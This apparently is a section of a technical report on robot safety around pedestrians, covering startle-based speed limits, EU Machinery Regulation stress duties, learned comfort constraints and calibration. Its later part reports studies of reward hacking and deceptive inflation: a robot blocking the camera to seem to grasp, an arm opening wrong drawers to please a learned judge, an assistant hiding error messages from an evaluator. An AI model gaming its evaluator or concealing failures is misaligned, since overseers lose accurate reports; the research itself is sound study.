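Many safety proofs assume that nothing around the robot reacts to it. *Predictive Semantic Safety*, for example, assumes that the future motion of surrounding objects does not depend on the command the filter is evaluating. According to the paper, accounting for reactions would require either predictions for each possible command or cautious limits on how strong the reactions could be.

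Such limits can require a lot of space. In the worked example for separation monitoring, raising the person's assumed speed from 1.6 to 2.5 metres per second to allow for a startle would increase the required distance from 1.90 to 2.53 metres. The robot would have to keep that distance from everyone, because it can't predict who will be startled.

The Expectable Motion Unit reduces the chance of a startle instead. Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, describe it as a scheme that scales a robot's speed according to its distance from the person and how often people are startled or surprised. Its developers first ran an experiment with 29 participants to find out how frequently involuntary movements occur at different speeds and distances. They then turned these frequencies into a rule for the robot's motion:

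highest permitted speed at distance d = the largest v for which P(involuntary movement | v, d) ≤ p_max.

Engineers choose p_max, the highest acceptable probability of an involuntary movement. As an invented example, suppose they set it to 5%. When the robot is half a metre away, 4% of people flinch if it moves at 0.25 metres per second, and 12% flinch if it moves at 0.5 metres per second. The robot may then drive at 0.25 metres per second at that distance, but not at 0.5. If only 4% flinch at 0.5 metres per second when the robot is a metre away, it may drive at that speed there. The robot would also have to obey any lower speed limit that protects people from injury on contact.

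The rule is only as accurate as the frequencies behind it. Even if none of 29 people flinched at a certain speed and distance, the true rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Speed and distance also leave out much of what makes a robot surprising. An approach from behind or a sudden change of direction may startle someone at a speed that would not bother them if they expected the motion. Hard braking by a safety filter may also startle them, so the correction could cause the flinch that makes the robot dangerous.

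Unlike a pedestrian looking at a phone, participants in an experiment know that a robot is about to move. Nertinger and colleagues expect the scheme's assurance to depend on human factors, because people differ widely in how safe they feel. A robot that keeps to a 5% startle limit on average could startle everyone once in 20 encounters, or startle one person in 20 every time.

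## Can comfort itself be made a hard constraint?

A cap on how often people flinch is already a hard constraint on one kind of discomfort, imposed because a flinch can lead to an injury. Engineers could go further and require that the delivery robot never frighten people, even when nobody would get hurt.

### The case for a fixed limit

Severe fear can itself be a harm. A hospital patient who panics when a robot comes round the corner has suffered even if the robot stops in time, and may avoid the corridor afterwards.

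If comfort is only a soft objective, a large enough time saving can always outweigh such a fright. Suppose the fast corridor pass scores 3 comfort points less than the slow one and saves 9 seconds. At 0.2 points per second, the saving is worth 1.8 points, so the robot passes slowly. If the operator doubles that rate on a busy afternoon, the saving is worth 3.6 points and the robot takes the fast pass. A hard comfort limit would rule out the fast pass however late the parcel was.

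Few people would want a robot carrying a defibrillator to wait because someone in the corridor dislikes robots. A limit that forbids only severe fear would cause fewer such problems, but most experiments make people only mildly uneasy, so engineers have little data for setting one. Comfort also has to yield to physical safety. A robot should startle one person if that is the only way to avoid hitting another. A "hard" comfort limit can therefore only mean one that the robot may not exceed for the sake of speed or convenience.

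### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), addresses psychological stress in two passages of Annex III. Section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress or reduce them "to the minimum possible". An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so this section does not protect the person by the wall.

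Section 1.3.7, on moving parts, has no such restriction. Manufacturers must adapt how they prevent dangerous contact and "psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery" to the way people and the machine share a space, including when they do not work together. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, gives the example of a worker passing a mail delivery robot in a hallway. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, concludes that a manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the stress of encountering a robot, whose height alone might intimidate patients, children or older people.

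Neither section sets a maximum speed, a minimum distance or a stress score. Manufacturers do not have to take "to the minimum possible" so literally that they keep the robot out of the corridor, because the Regulation requires them only to come as close as they can to any objectives that the state of the art puts out of reach. They must still assess and reduce stress, and a hard limit is one way to reduce it. They must also try to remove a hazard through design first, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. A warning sign is therefore probably not enough if the robot could drive more slowly.

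The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) gives 14 January, but the consolidated legal text includes a correction to the later date.

Manufacturers have little guidance on how to comply with the duty to prevent stress. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials confirmed that the Commission's guide to the Regulation will not be binding. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The chapter on autonomous mobile machines was still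 unfinished. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) does not list psychological stress as a topic, but a general review of the old guide was under way and might still cover it.

Standards that the EU recognises could fill the gap. In April 2026, the Commission was reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to restrict their recognition where they do not cover new or updated requirements. For industrial robots, EU-OSHA describes limits on contact force and pressure in ISO 10218-2, but its advice on stress is qualitative. For example, people should be able to see a robot start to move, and its path should be predictable and logical.

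A learned comfort limit could bring further legal duties. European Union rules forbid the machine or its operators to change settings, even while the machine learns, if the change could create a hazardous situation. If the limit performs a safety function and keeps learning after the sale, an independent body must assess that part of the machine. It is less clear whether this applies to a network that engineers train once and then freeze. The guide's drafters held such varied positions on AI safety functions that their subgroup's leader wrote a base proposal for everyone to comment on.

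Social Europe's critical commentary *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* explains that a 2026 reform removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

### A fixed limit on distance and speed

The simplest way to constrain comfort is to limit something a sensor can measure. Neggers and colleagues' example threshold, a comfort rating of 6 out of 7, corresponded to a passing distance of 80 centimetres between centres. A safety filter can enforce such a distance just as it would one chosen to prevent injury.

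But a minimum distance puts no limit on speed when the robot is level with the person, and the person can break it by walking up to the robot. Engineers could avoid both problems by limiting the speed in proportion to the gap:

speed ≤ 0.8 × gap,

with the speed in metres per second and the gap in metres. The factor 0.8 is only an example. In the corridor, with the full gap of 1.1 metres, the robot could pass at 0.88 metres per second and cover the six metres in just under 7 seconds. With a gap of 0.4 metres, it would have to slow to 0.32 metres per second.

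If someone walks up to the robot, it can stay within this limit by stopping, provided that it can brake fast enough. When it is travelling at the maximum allowed speed, it must slow down 0.8 times as fast as the gap shrinks. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second and it drives towards them at v, the required braking is 0.8 × (v + 1.6). The delivery robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it can always stay within the limit if its top speed near people is 0.9 metres per second. This calculation ignores reaction time and sensor errors.

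Engineers can prove that the robot obeys this limit, but not that people will be comfortable. Someone may still be uncomfortable when a robot comes from behind at 0.8 metres per second or stops in front of them.

### A threshold on a learned score

A learned comfort model can include direction, context and whatever else people's ratings depend on. Engineers could therefore require the predicted comfort to stay above a threshold. The threshold has to come from ratings or from questions about whether a pass was acceptable, because scores learned from comparisons alone have no natural zero. If an acceptable pass competes with a reference score r₀ in the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person accepts a pass with score r is

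P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₀ − r)).

For a probability of 90%, the score must exceed r₀ by ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

A planner that looks for the fastest permitted trajectory will tend to choose one whose comfort the model overestimates. Suppose the constraint requires a predicted rating of at least 5, and the planner considers 100 fast trajectories that people would all rate 4.5. If the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 of the trajectories will get a predicted rating above 5. The planner will choose one of these, although none of the 100 is acceptable.

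The robot may also have no acceptable option. It can usually avoid hitting someone who is standing still by stopping. But some people dislike a stationary robot in a corridor more than a moving one, so both stopping and continuing could fall below the comfort threshold. A safety filter works only if every permitted state offers at least one command that keeps the robot in a permitted state, and engineers can't assume this is true of a set of comfortable states. They could apply the threshold before the robot enters the corridor, when it can still wait out of the way.

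### Constraints learned from demonstrations

Engineers can also try to learn a constraint from what a careful operator avoids. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) divides the space of possible situations into cells and tries to identify the forbidden ones. The method treats every cell that a demonstration passes through as safe. It then generates trajectories that would have met the demonstrator's objective better than the demonstrated ones, and infers that the demonstrator avoided them because each contains at least one forbidden cell.

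Suppose the operator passes 0.8 metres from the person, although passing at 0.4 metres would have been quicker. If the quicker route crosses only one cell that the operator never visited, that cell must be forbidden. If it crosses three such cells, at least one must be forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations.

This inference assumes that the demonstrator would have taken the more efficient route if it had been allowed, which is often false for comfort. An operator may leave more room to be polite but still accept a narrower gap for an urgent delivery. The method would then turn a preference into a prohibition.

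Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, went a step further and learned a barrier function with a safety proof. They believed that theirs were the first results of this kind. Their method draws a small ball around each state the expert visited, and the union of these balls forms the demonstrated region. The function h must be positive at the expert's states and negative throughout a layer around the region, so the learned safe set stays inside it. The proof needs several conditions:

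- Engineers know how commands change the state of the system.
- The entire demonstrated region lies within the states that are actually safe.
- The data are dense enough, and h and the system change slowly enough, for conditions checked at the sampled states to hold between them.
- Throughout the region, some available command satisfies the barrier condition.

To see why density matters, suppose h is at most −0.1 at every sample in the outer layer and changes by at most L = 2 per metre. At r metres from the nearest sample, h is at most −0.1 + 2r, so it is guaranteed to be negative throughout the layer only if every point there is less than 5 centimetres from a sample.

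Keeping every point in one square metre within 0.05 metres of a sample takes a square grid of about 200 points. If the state also includes two velocity components, each with a range of 1 metre per second, the same 0.05 limit takes a finer grid of about 160,000 points. A computer can generate samples for the outer layer, but the expert has to provide the states and commands inside the region. The requirements can also conflict, because h must change from positive to negative over a short distance without being too steep.

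Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem for a two-dimensional test problem. They also tested the method on simulated collision avoidance between two drones, using demonstrations from an existing controller and from people playing a video game.

For comfort, the second condition assumes that the demonstrations, and everything close to them, were comfortable for the person by the wall, but this is what engineers want to find out. If the assumption is true, the robot will stay in comfortable states, but if the operator frightened the person, the proof only guarantees that the robot will stay in a region that includes frightening states. The first condition is also hard to meet because the state includes a pedestrian whose reactions to the robot no one can model exactly.

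*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than only those where failure has already happened. The learned constraint therefore depends on the dynamics of the robot that provided the data.

Suppose failure means coming within 0.5 metres of a person standing still. A robot that drives straight towards them at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, so failure is inevitable once the gap is less than 1.5 metres. With brakes twice as strong, this distance is 1 metre, and with brakes half as strong, it is 2.5 metres. The distance changes with the robot's brakes even if the person's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't measure how far away they want the robot to stay.

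The learned set is useful for the robot it was learned on because it contains exactly the states that a safety filter must keep that robot out of. But if engineers transfer the set to a robot with weaker brakes, that robot may be unable to stop in time, while a robot with stronger brakes would keep further away than necessary.

### A calibration example

Engineers can account for a comfort model's errors with conformal prediction, which uses the errors from past trials to set a margin. Suppose a robot passes each of 99 people once, and each person rates their comfort from 1 to 7. The error for each pass is the predicted rating minus the reported one, so it is positive when the model overestimated comfort.

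If the next trial is comparable, the margin for a target of 90% is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. In general, for n trials and a target of p, engineers use the error with the rank

k = (n + 1) × p, rounded up.

A finite margin requires at least nine trials for a 90% target, 19 for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target. With nine trials, the margin for a 90% target is the largest error. With eight, it would be the ninth-smallest error, because 9 × 0.9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight errors.

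Suppose the 90th smallest error is 1.5 points, and engineers want people to give ratings of at least 5. The robot may then make a proposed pass only if the predicted rating for that pass is at least 6.5. On one of the curves that Neggers and colleagues fitted to ratings of a slow humanoid, a rating of 5 corresponds to 0.69 metres between centres and a rating of 6.5 to 1.14 metres. In the corridor, the 1.5-point margin would increase the required gap from 0.14 to 0.59 metres.

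The same curve levels off at 6.71, so no distance would be large enough if the margin exceeded 1.71 points, which could easily happen. In the video ratings that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues collected, the standard deviation around the average was about a fifth of the scale, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the model's errors were normally distributed with this spread, the margin would be about 1.5 points for a 90% target, which would still let the robot pass people, and 2.0 for a 95% target, which would not. The estimate is rough, because people may disagree less about very comfortable passes.

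### What the 90% covers

The guarantee limits failures as a share of all passes the planner proposes, including those the robot rejects. At most 10% of proposals should have a predicted rating of 6.5 or more and a reported rating below 5. If the robot rejects 60% of proposals, these failures could make up a quarter of the passes it carries out.

If the robot replaces a rejected proposal with a wider pass, it behaves differently than it did in the calibration trials, and the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers would need new trials with the final software. If they randomly choose 29 new people from those the robot will meet, and all 29 report at least 5, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such encounters fall below the limit. With 100 people, they can draw the same conclusion with up to four lower ratings.

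The 90% coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration trials. One set of 99 trials may contain unusually easygoing people, which makes the margin too small. The true coverage after a single calibration will usually lie between about 84% and 95%.

Even exact coverage of 90% doesn't protect each person equally. Suppose one person in 20 walks with a stick, and the margin covers only 40% of encounters with them. If it covers 92.6% of encounters with everyone else, the average is still 90%. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each group, but each group needs at least nine trials, and the robot has to recognise which group someone belongs to.

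Repeated ratings from one person also can't be treated as ratings from separate people. If 20 people each rate five passes, engineers can take each person's largest error and use the 19th smallest of these 20 errors as the margin. This margin has at least a 90% probability of covering the errors on all five passes for a comparable new person.

A personal guarantee would require at least nine comparable ratings from one person, and a hospital visitor may meet the robot only once. An office worker could rate it every day but may be used to it by the ninth pass. The earlier errors would then no longer be comparable, and the margin may be wider than necessary. The margin could also become too narrow if a software update made the robot brake more abruptly or the corridor became more crowded.

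All these calculations concern reported comfort. They do not correct for people who rate a robot politely after it has frightened them.

### Comparison with a plain distance limit

A distance limit applies to everyone the robot detects, including people unlike any of the volunteers. An inspector can check it with a tape measure, and it stays the same when people's habits change. A safety filter can enforce it as long as its assumptions about sensors, brakes and people's movements hold. A learned comfort threshold provides only a statistical guarantee about people's answers to questions about comfort, even if the robot never breaks it.

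A learned threshold can forbid passes that frighten people even when the robot keeps its distance, such as a fast approach from behind. This advantage justifies the extra complexity only if the model predicts discomfort well. The predictor that Jafari and colleagues built from six motion features did barely better than always predicting "comfortable". A constraint based on such a weak model would reject many harmless passes and permit many uncomfortable ones.

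Engineers can instead use people's ratings to choose a fixed limit. In the rule speed ≤ 0.8 × gap, they could test several values for the factor 0.8, choose one that enough people find comfortable, and confirm it with new participants. The robot would then enforce a simple rule that doesn't change while it drives. If the ratings show that people need more room when the robot comes from behind, engineers can set a lower factor for that direction. If later ratings showed that a factor needed to change, the manufacturer would decide whether to change it.

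## Can training a robot to seem safe make it less safe?

People's ratings describe how a pass felt, whether engineers use them to train a reward model or to choose a fixed limit. A robot that learns to earn high ratings might therefore come to feel safer without being safer. The argument has four steps:

1. Ratings depend on what people perceive.
2. Some changes make a robot seem safer without reducing the risk of injury.
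3. Training that rewards high ratings will find such changes if they cost less than real improvements.
4. Perceived safety and physical safety can therefore separate.

The robot can even become more dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot passes the person by the wall at v metres per second over a six-metre stretch, and the person gives it a rating of 7 − 2v. If each second costs 0.2 points, the robot maximises

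7 − 2v − 0.2 × 6/v.

The best speed is 0.77 metres per second, which has a rating of 5.45. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.15 metres to stop from that speed.

Suppose a friendly face makes people half as sensitive to speed, so that the rating is 7 − v. The best speed rises to 1.10 metres per second and the rating to 5.90, but the stopping distance doubles to 0.30 metres. The danger grows because the face reduces how much slowing down improves the rating. If the face had instead added a point at every speed, the best speed would have stayed the same.

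### What people can perceive

People can see a robot's speed and distance, but not the state of its brakes or the blind spots of its sensors. Two robots that differ only in their brakes will get the same ratings until someone steps in front of them. Raters are also unlikely to see rare failures. If a robot fails dangerously once in 1,000 passes, someone who experiences 20 passes has a 98% chance of never seeing a failure.

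Raters also respond to more than the outcome. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators compared pairs of control programs on real robots and scored how much of the task each had completed. In 11% of the comparisons, their preference did not match these scores. Some preferred the program that moved less sluggishly or succeeded on the first try. Such preferences are useful information about quality, but they also let a robot earn approval through the way it performs a task.

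### Better impressions at the same risk

Many changes make a robot both seem safer and be safer. In the corridor, a slower pass with a wider gap is more comfortable and also gives the robot more room to stop. The argument requires only that some changes improve the impression without reducing the risk, and a robot's appearance provides several examples. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy. It adds that people often perceive soft robots as gentle, although softness alone does not limit contact force.

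Trust can also rise quickly. In *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (2025), people took part in a bathing demonstration with a soft robot for less than five minutes. The share who gave robots the highest trust rating rose from 21.3% to 39.6%, while the researchers were still improving the robot's ability to detect contact. Seeing the robot work gave participants some reason for confidence, but such a short demonstration reveals little about rare failures.

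The way a robot moves can have a similar effect. In *SRL Proxemics*, people perceived the most risk when a wearable robotic limb entered the space near their body, rather than when it carried out its task. A gentler entry could therefore improve ratings even if the limb then worked with as much force as before.

Conversely, training may fail to reward a useful change. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes an experiment in which legible motion cut the time people needed to infer a robot's goal by 33% but did not make them feel safer. Training based only on perceived safety would not have rewarded that improvement.

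### What training on approval finds

The best-known example is from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). OpenAI's post about this research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to the evaluators' single viewpoint. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

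This example concerns success at a task rather than safety, and the post does not report how often it happened. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *CriticHack*, using a learned model as the judge instead of people. They trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the arm's attempt. They then tested the trained programs on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

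| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score improved the success rate but almost tripled the share of trials in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. Two common checks, the success rate and Robometer's overall accuracy, would not have revealed this. In simulation, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer.

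Luo and colleagues explain that most early attempts achieved little and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Training replaced the low-scoring attempts with both successes and wrong drawers. In the type of training they analysed, which also penalises departures from the original behaviour, the ideal result is

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z,

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table applies this formula to the delivery robot, with invented scores and β = 1.

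| Pass | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with room to stop | 0.80 | 20% | 29% |
| Smooth, with too little room to stop | 0.75 | 15% | 20% |
| Jerky, with room to stop | 0.20 | 65% | 51% |

The safest smooth pass has the highest score, but the share of unsafe passes rises from 15% to 20%. With β = 0.1, that share would rise to 31%.

Engineers can check for this problem before training by sorting the untrained robot's passes by physical risk and seeing whether the risky ones score higher than the passes they could replace. Luo and colleagues' version of this check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies. They also repaired the reward by scoring images in which a program had returned the other objects to their original places, as the last row of their results shows.

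None of these experiments trained a robot on comfort ratings and then measured the risk of injury. They show that optimisation can exploit a judge's mistakes, but not how often this would make a robot near pedestrians more dangerous.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what an AI system learns from people who see only part of its behaviour. In one example, a software assistant tries to install a program, and the evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation loses 5 points. The assistant can hide the error message, but the evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 5 + r points.

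An empty log can mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried, which costs nothing. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has probability p, an empty log appears to cost p(5 + r) points. Training will therefore favour hiding failures over showing them if

p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. An evaluator who thinks there is only a 20% chance of a hidden failure will deduct 2 points for an empty log, although the true penalty for a hidden failure is 10 points. The penalty for a visible failure would have been 5 points.

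Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a program appears to perform better than it would appear to if it did what was truly best, and people overestimate it more. The definition does not require intent. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the program gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. For example, a delivery robot might always arrive late because it stops and flashes its lights for everyone it meets to show that it has detected them.

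At least one of the two problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation and that training finds the behaviour that looks best.

In the corridor, a hidden error would be a near miss behind someone's back, which won't lower their rating if they don't notice it. Training would then reduce the near misses that people see, but it might not reduce the unseen ones and could even increase them. A person could rate the robot honestly and consistently without noticing these near misses, so more ratings from the same viewpoint would not help.

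Engineers can try to model what the evaluator cannot see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated tests where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices fit several different rewards, and the program still hid its errors. The researchers also assumed that they knew exactly what the evaluator believed. With a robot, it is easier to record near misses with extra sensors and score them separately.

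### What a hard constraint limits

The main reply is that ratings need not determine how dangerous a robot can become. Suppose engineers test the delivery robot's brakes and limit its speed near people to 0.9 metres per second. The friendly face can then raise the speed from 0.77 to 0.9, but not to 1.10, and the stopping distance cannot exceed 0.20 metres. This works only if ratings do not affect the limit. In the experiment by Cosner and colleagues, a user's preferences set the safety filter itself, so this protection would have been weaker.

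However, a constraint limits only the risks it describes. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that limits for blunt impacts do not cover clamping, sharp tools, heat or electricity. A robot carrying hot soup could keep the required distance from everyone and still spill it on someone who trips over its wheels. Training can still lead a robot to behave in ways that improve its ratings but increase a risk that no constraint covers.

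### People who stop being careful

People also protect themselves, and they may do so less around a robot that seems safe. The evacuation experiment mentioned at the beginning of the report is the classic example of such overtrust. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a room and then staged a fire with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions in the emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly.

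In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, and people followed it instead of leaving by the marked doorway they had come in through. In additional tests, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. A robot could send people into danger this way without touching them, so a constraint on collisions would not prevent it.

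Only about 13 of the 26 people had seen the robot make mistakes, so the result is less certain than it seems. Even though all 13 followed the robot, the true refusal rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Later results were also less extreme. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of people followed a robot that escorted them. This dropped to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, and to fewer than 12% if a crowd was also running the other way.

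*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely on a faulty robot more when they feel real danger, possibly because they shift responsibility to it. But people in a staged fire may also suspect that they can't be harmed. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) treats overtrust as a reason for evacuation robots to keep out of people's way rather than guide them.

There is less evidence on everyday caution near robots. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dancer improvising with a robot arm that another person was moving. The dancer began at a distance, watching the arm closely, and later bent down beneath it with their back exposed. The dancer took this risk deliberately, and one dancer's behavior is weak evidence about pedestrians. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is people who become too trusting after many routine handovers, which they say single-session experiments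 cannot detect.

If people become less cautious around a robot, they could cancel out a safety improvement. Suppose people step in front of the delivery robot in 1% of passes, and its safety system fails to stop it in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is one collision in 100,000 passes. If people come to trust the robot and step out in 5% of passes, the rate rises to one in 20,000, although the safety system works as well as before. Engineers would have to make the system fail one-fifth as often to keep the original risk. If a worst-case proof covers every way people might step out, their carelessness adds risk only if an assumption behind the proof fails, for example because a sensor misses someone.

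### A robot that looks as dangerous as it is

Instead of maximising perceived safety, designers could try to make it match the real risk, an aim called calibrated perception. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that people's trust should match what a robot can do. Pagliarani and colleagues, who call the aim perceptual alignment, point out that people who overestimate a robot's safety may come into unexpected contact with it, while people who underestimate its safety may avoid a useful machine.

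They recommend asking people to estimate properties such as a robot's sensing range and comparing the answers with measurements. In the corridor, the person by the wall could estimate the robot's stopping distance. If half the participants guess 0.2 metres too low and half guess 0.2 metres too high, the average error is zero, but half still expect the robot to stop sooner than it can. Researchers should therefore report underestimates and overestimates separately.

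They should also watch what people do. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less reliable. The ratings alone would have suggested that people were suitably cautious.

Questionnaires measure only perceived safety. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* includes a question about how severely a robot might injure the respondent, but its scores do not correspond to a known risk of injury. Such a scale can show whether people rank robots correctly by danger, but not whether they are as worried as they should be.

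Explanations do not reliably correct misplaced trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot in a simulated emergency, which helps only if the robot is right. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people tended to trust a healthcare robot over a person's memory whether the robot disclosed a little or a lot about its performance. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest introductory sessions where people experience a robot's limits, but a delivery robot also meets strangers who will never attend one.

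Calibration can make people less comfortable. In the example with the friendly face, removing the face lowers the rating from 5.90 to 5.45 and lengthens the pass from 5.5 to 7.7 seconds, but halves the stopping distance. Being a little more wary may help someone who can step aside, but a patient who cannot get out of bed would only be more afraid. For that patient, designers should reduce the danger itself rather than make the robot look more dangerous. If a robot is safer than it looks, calibration would make people more comfortable by giving them a more accurate impression.
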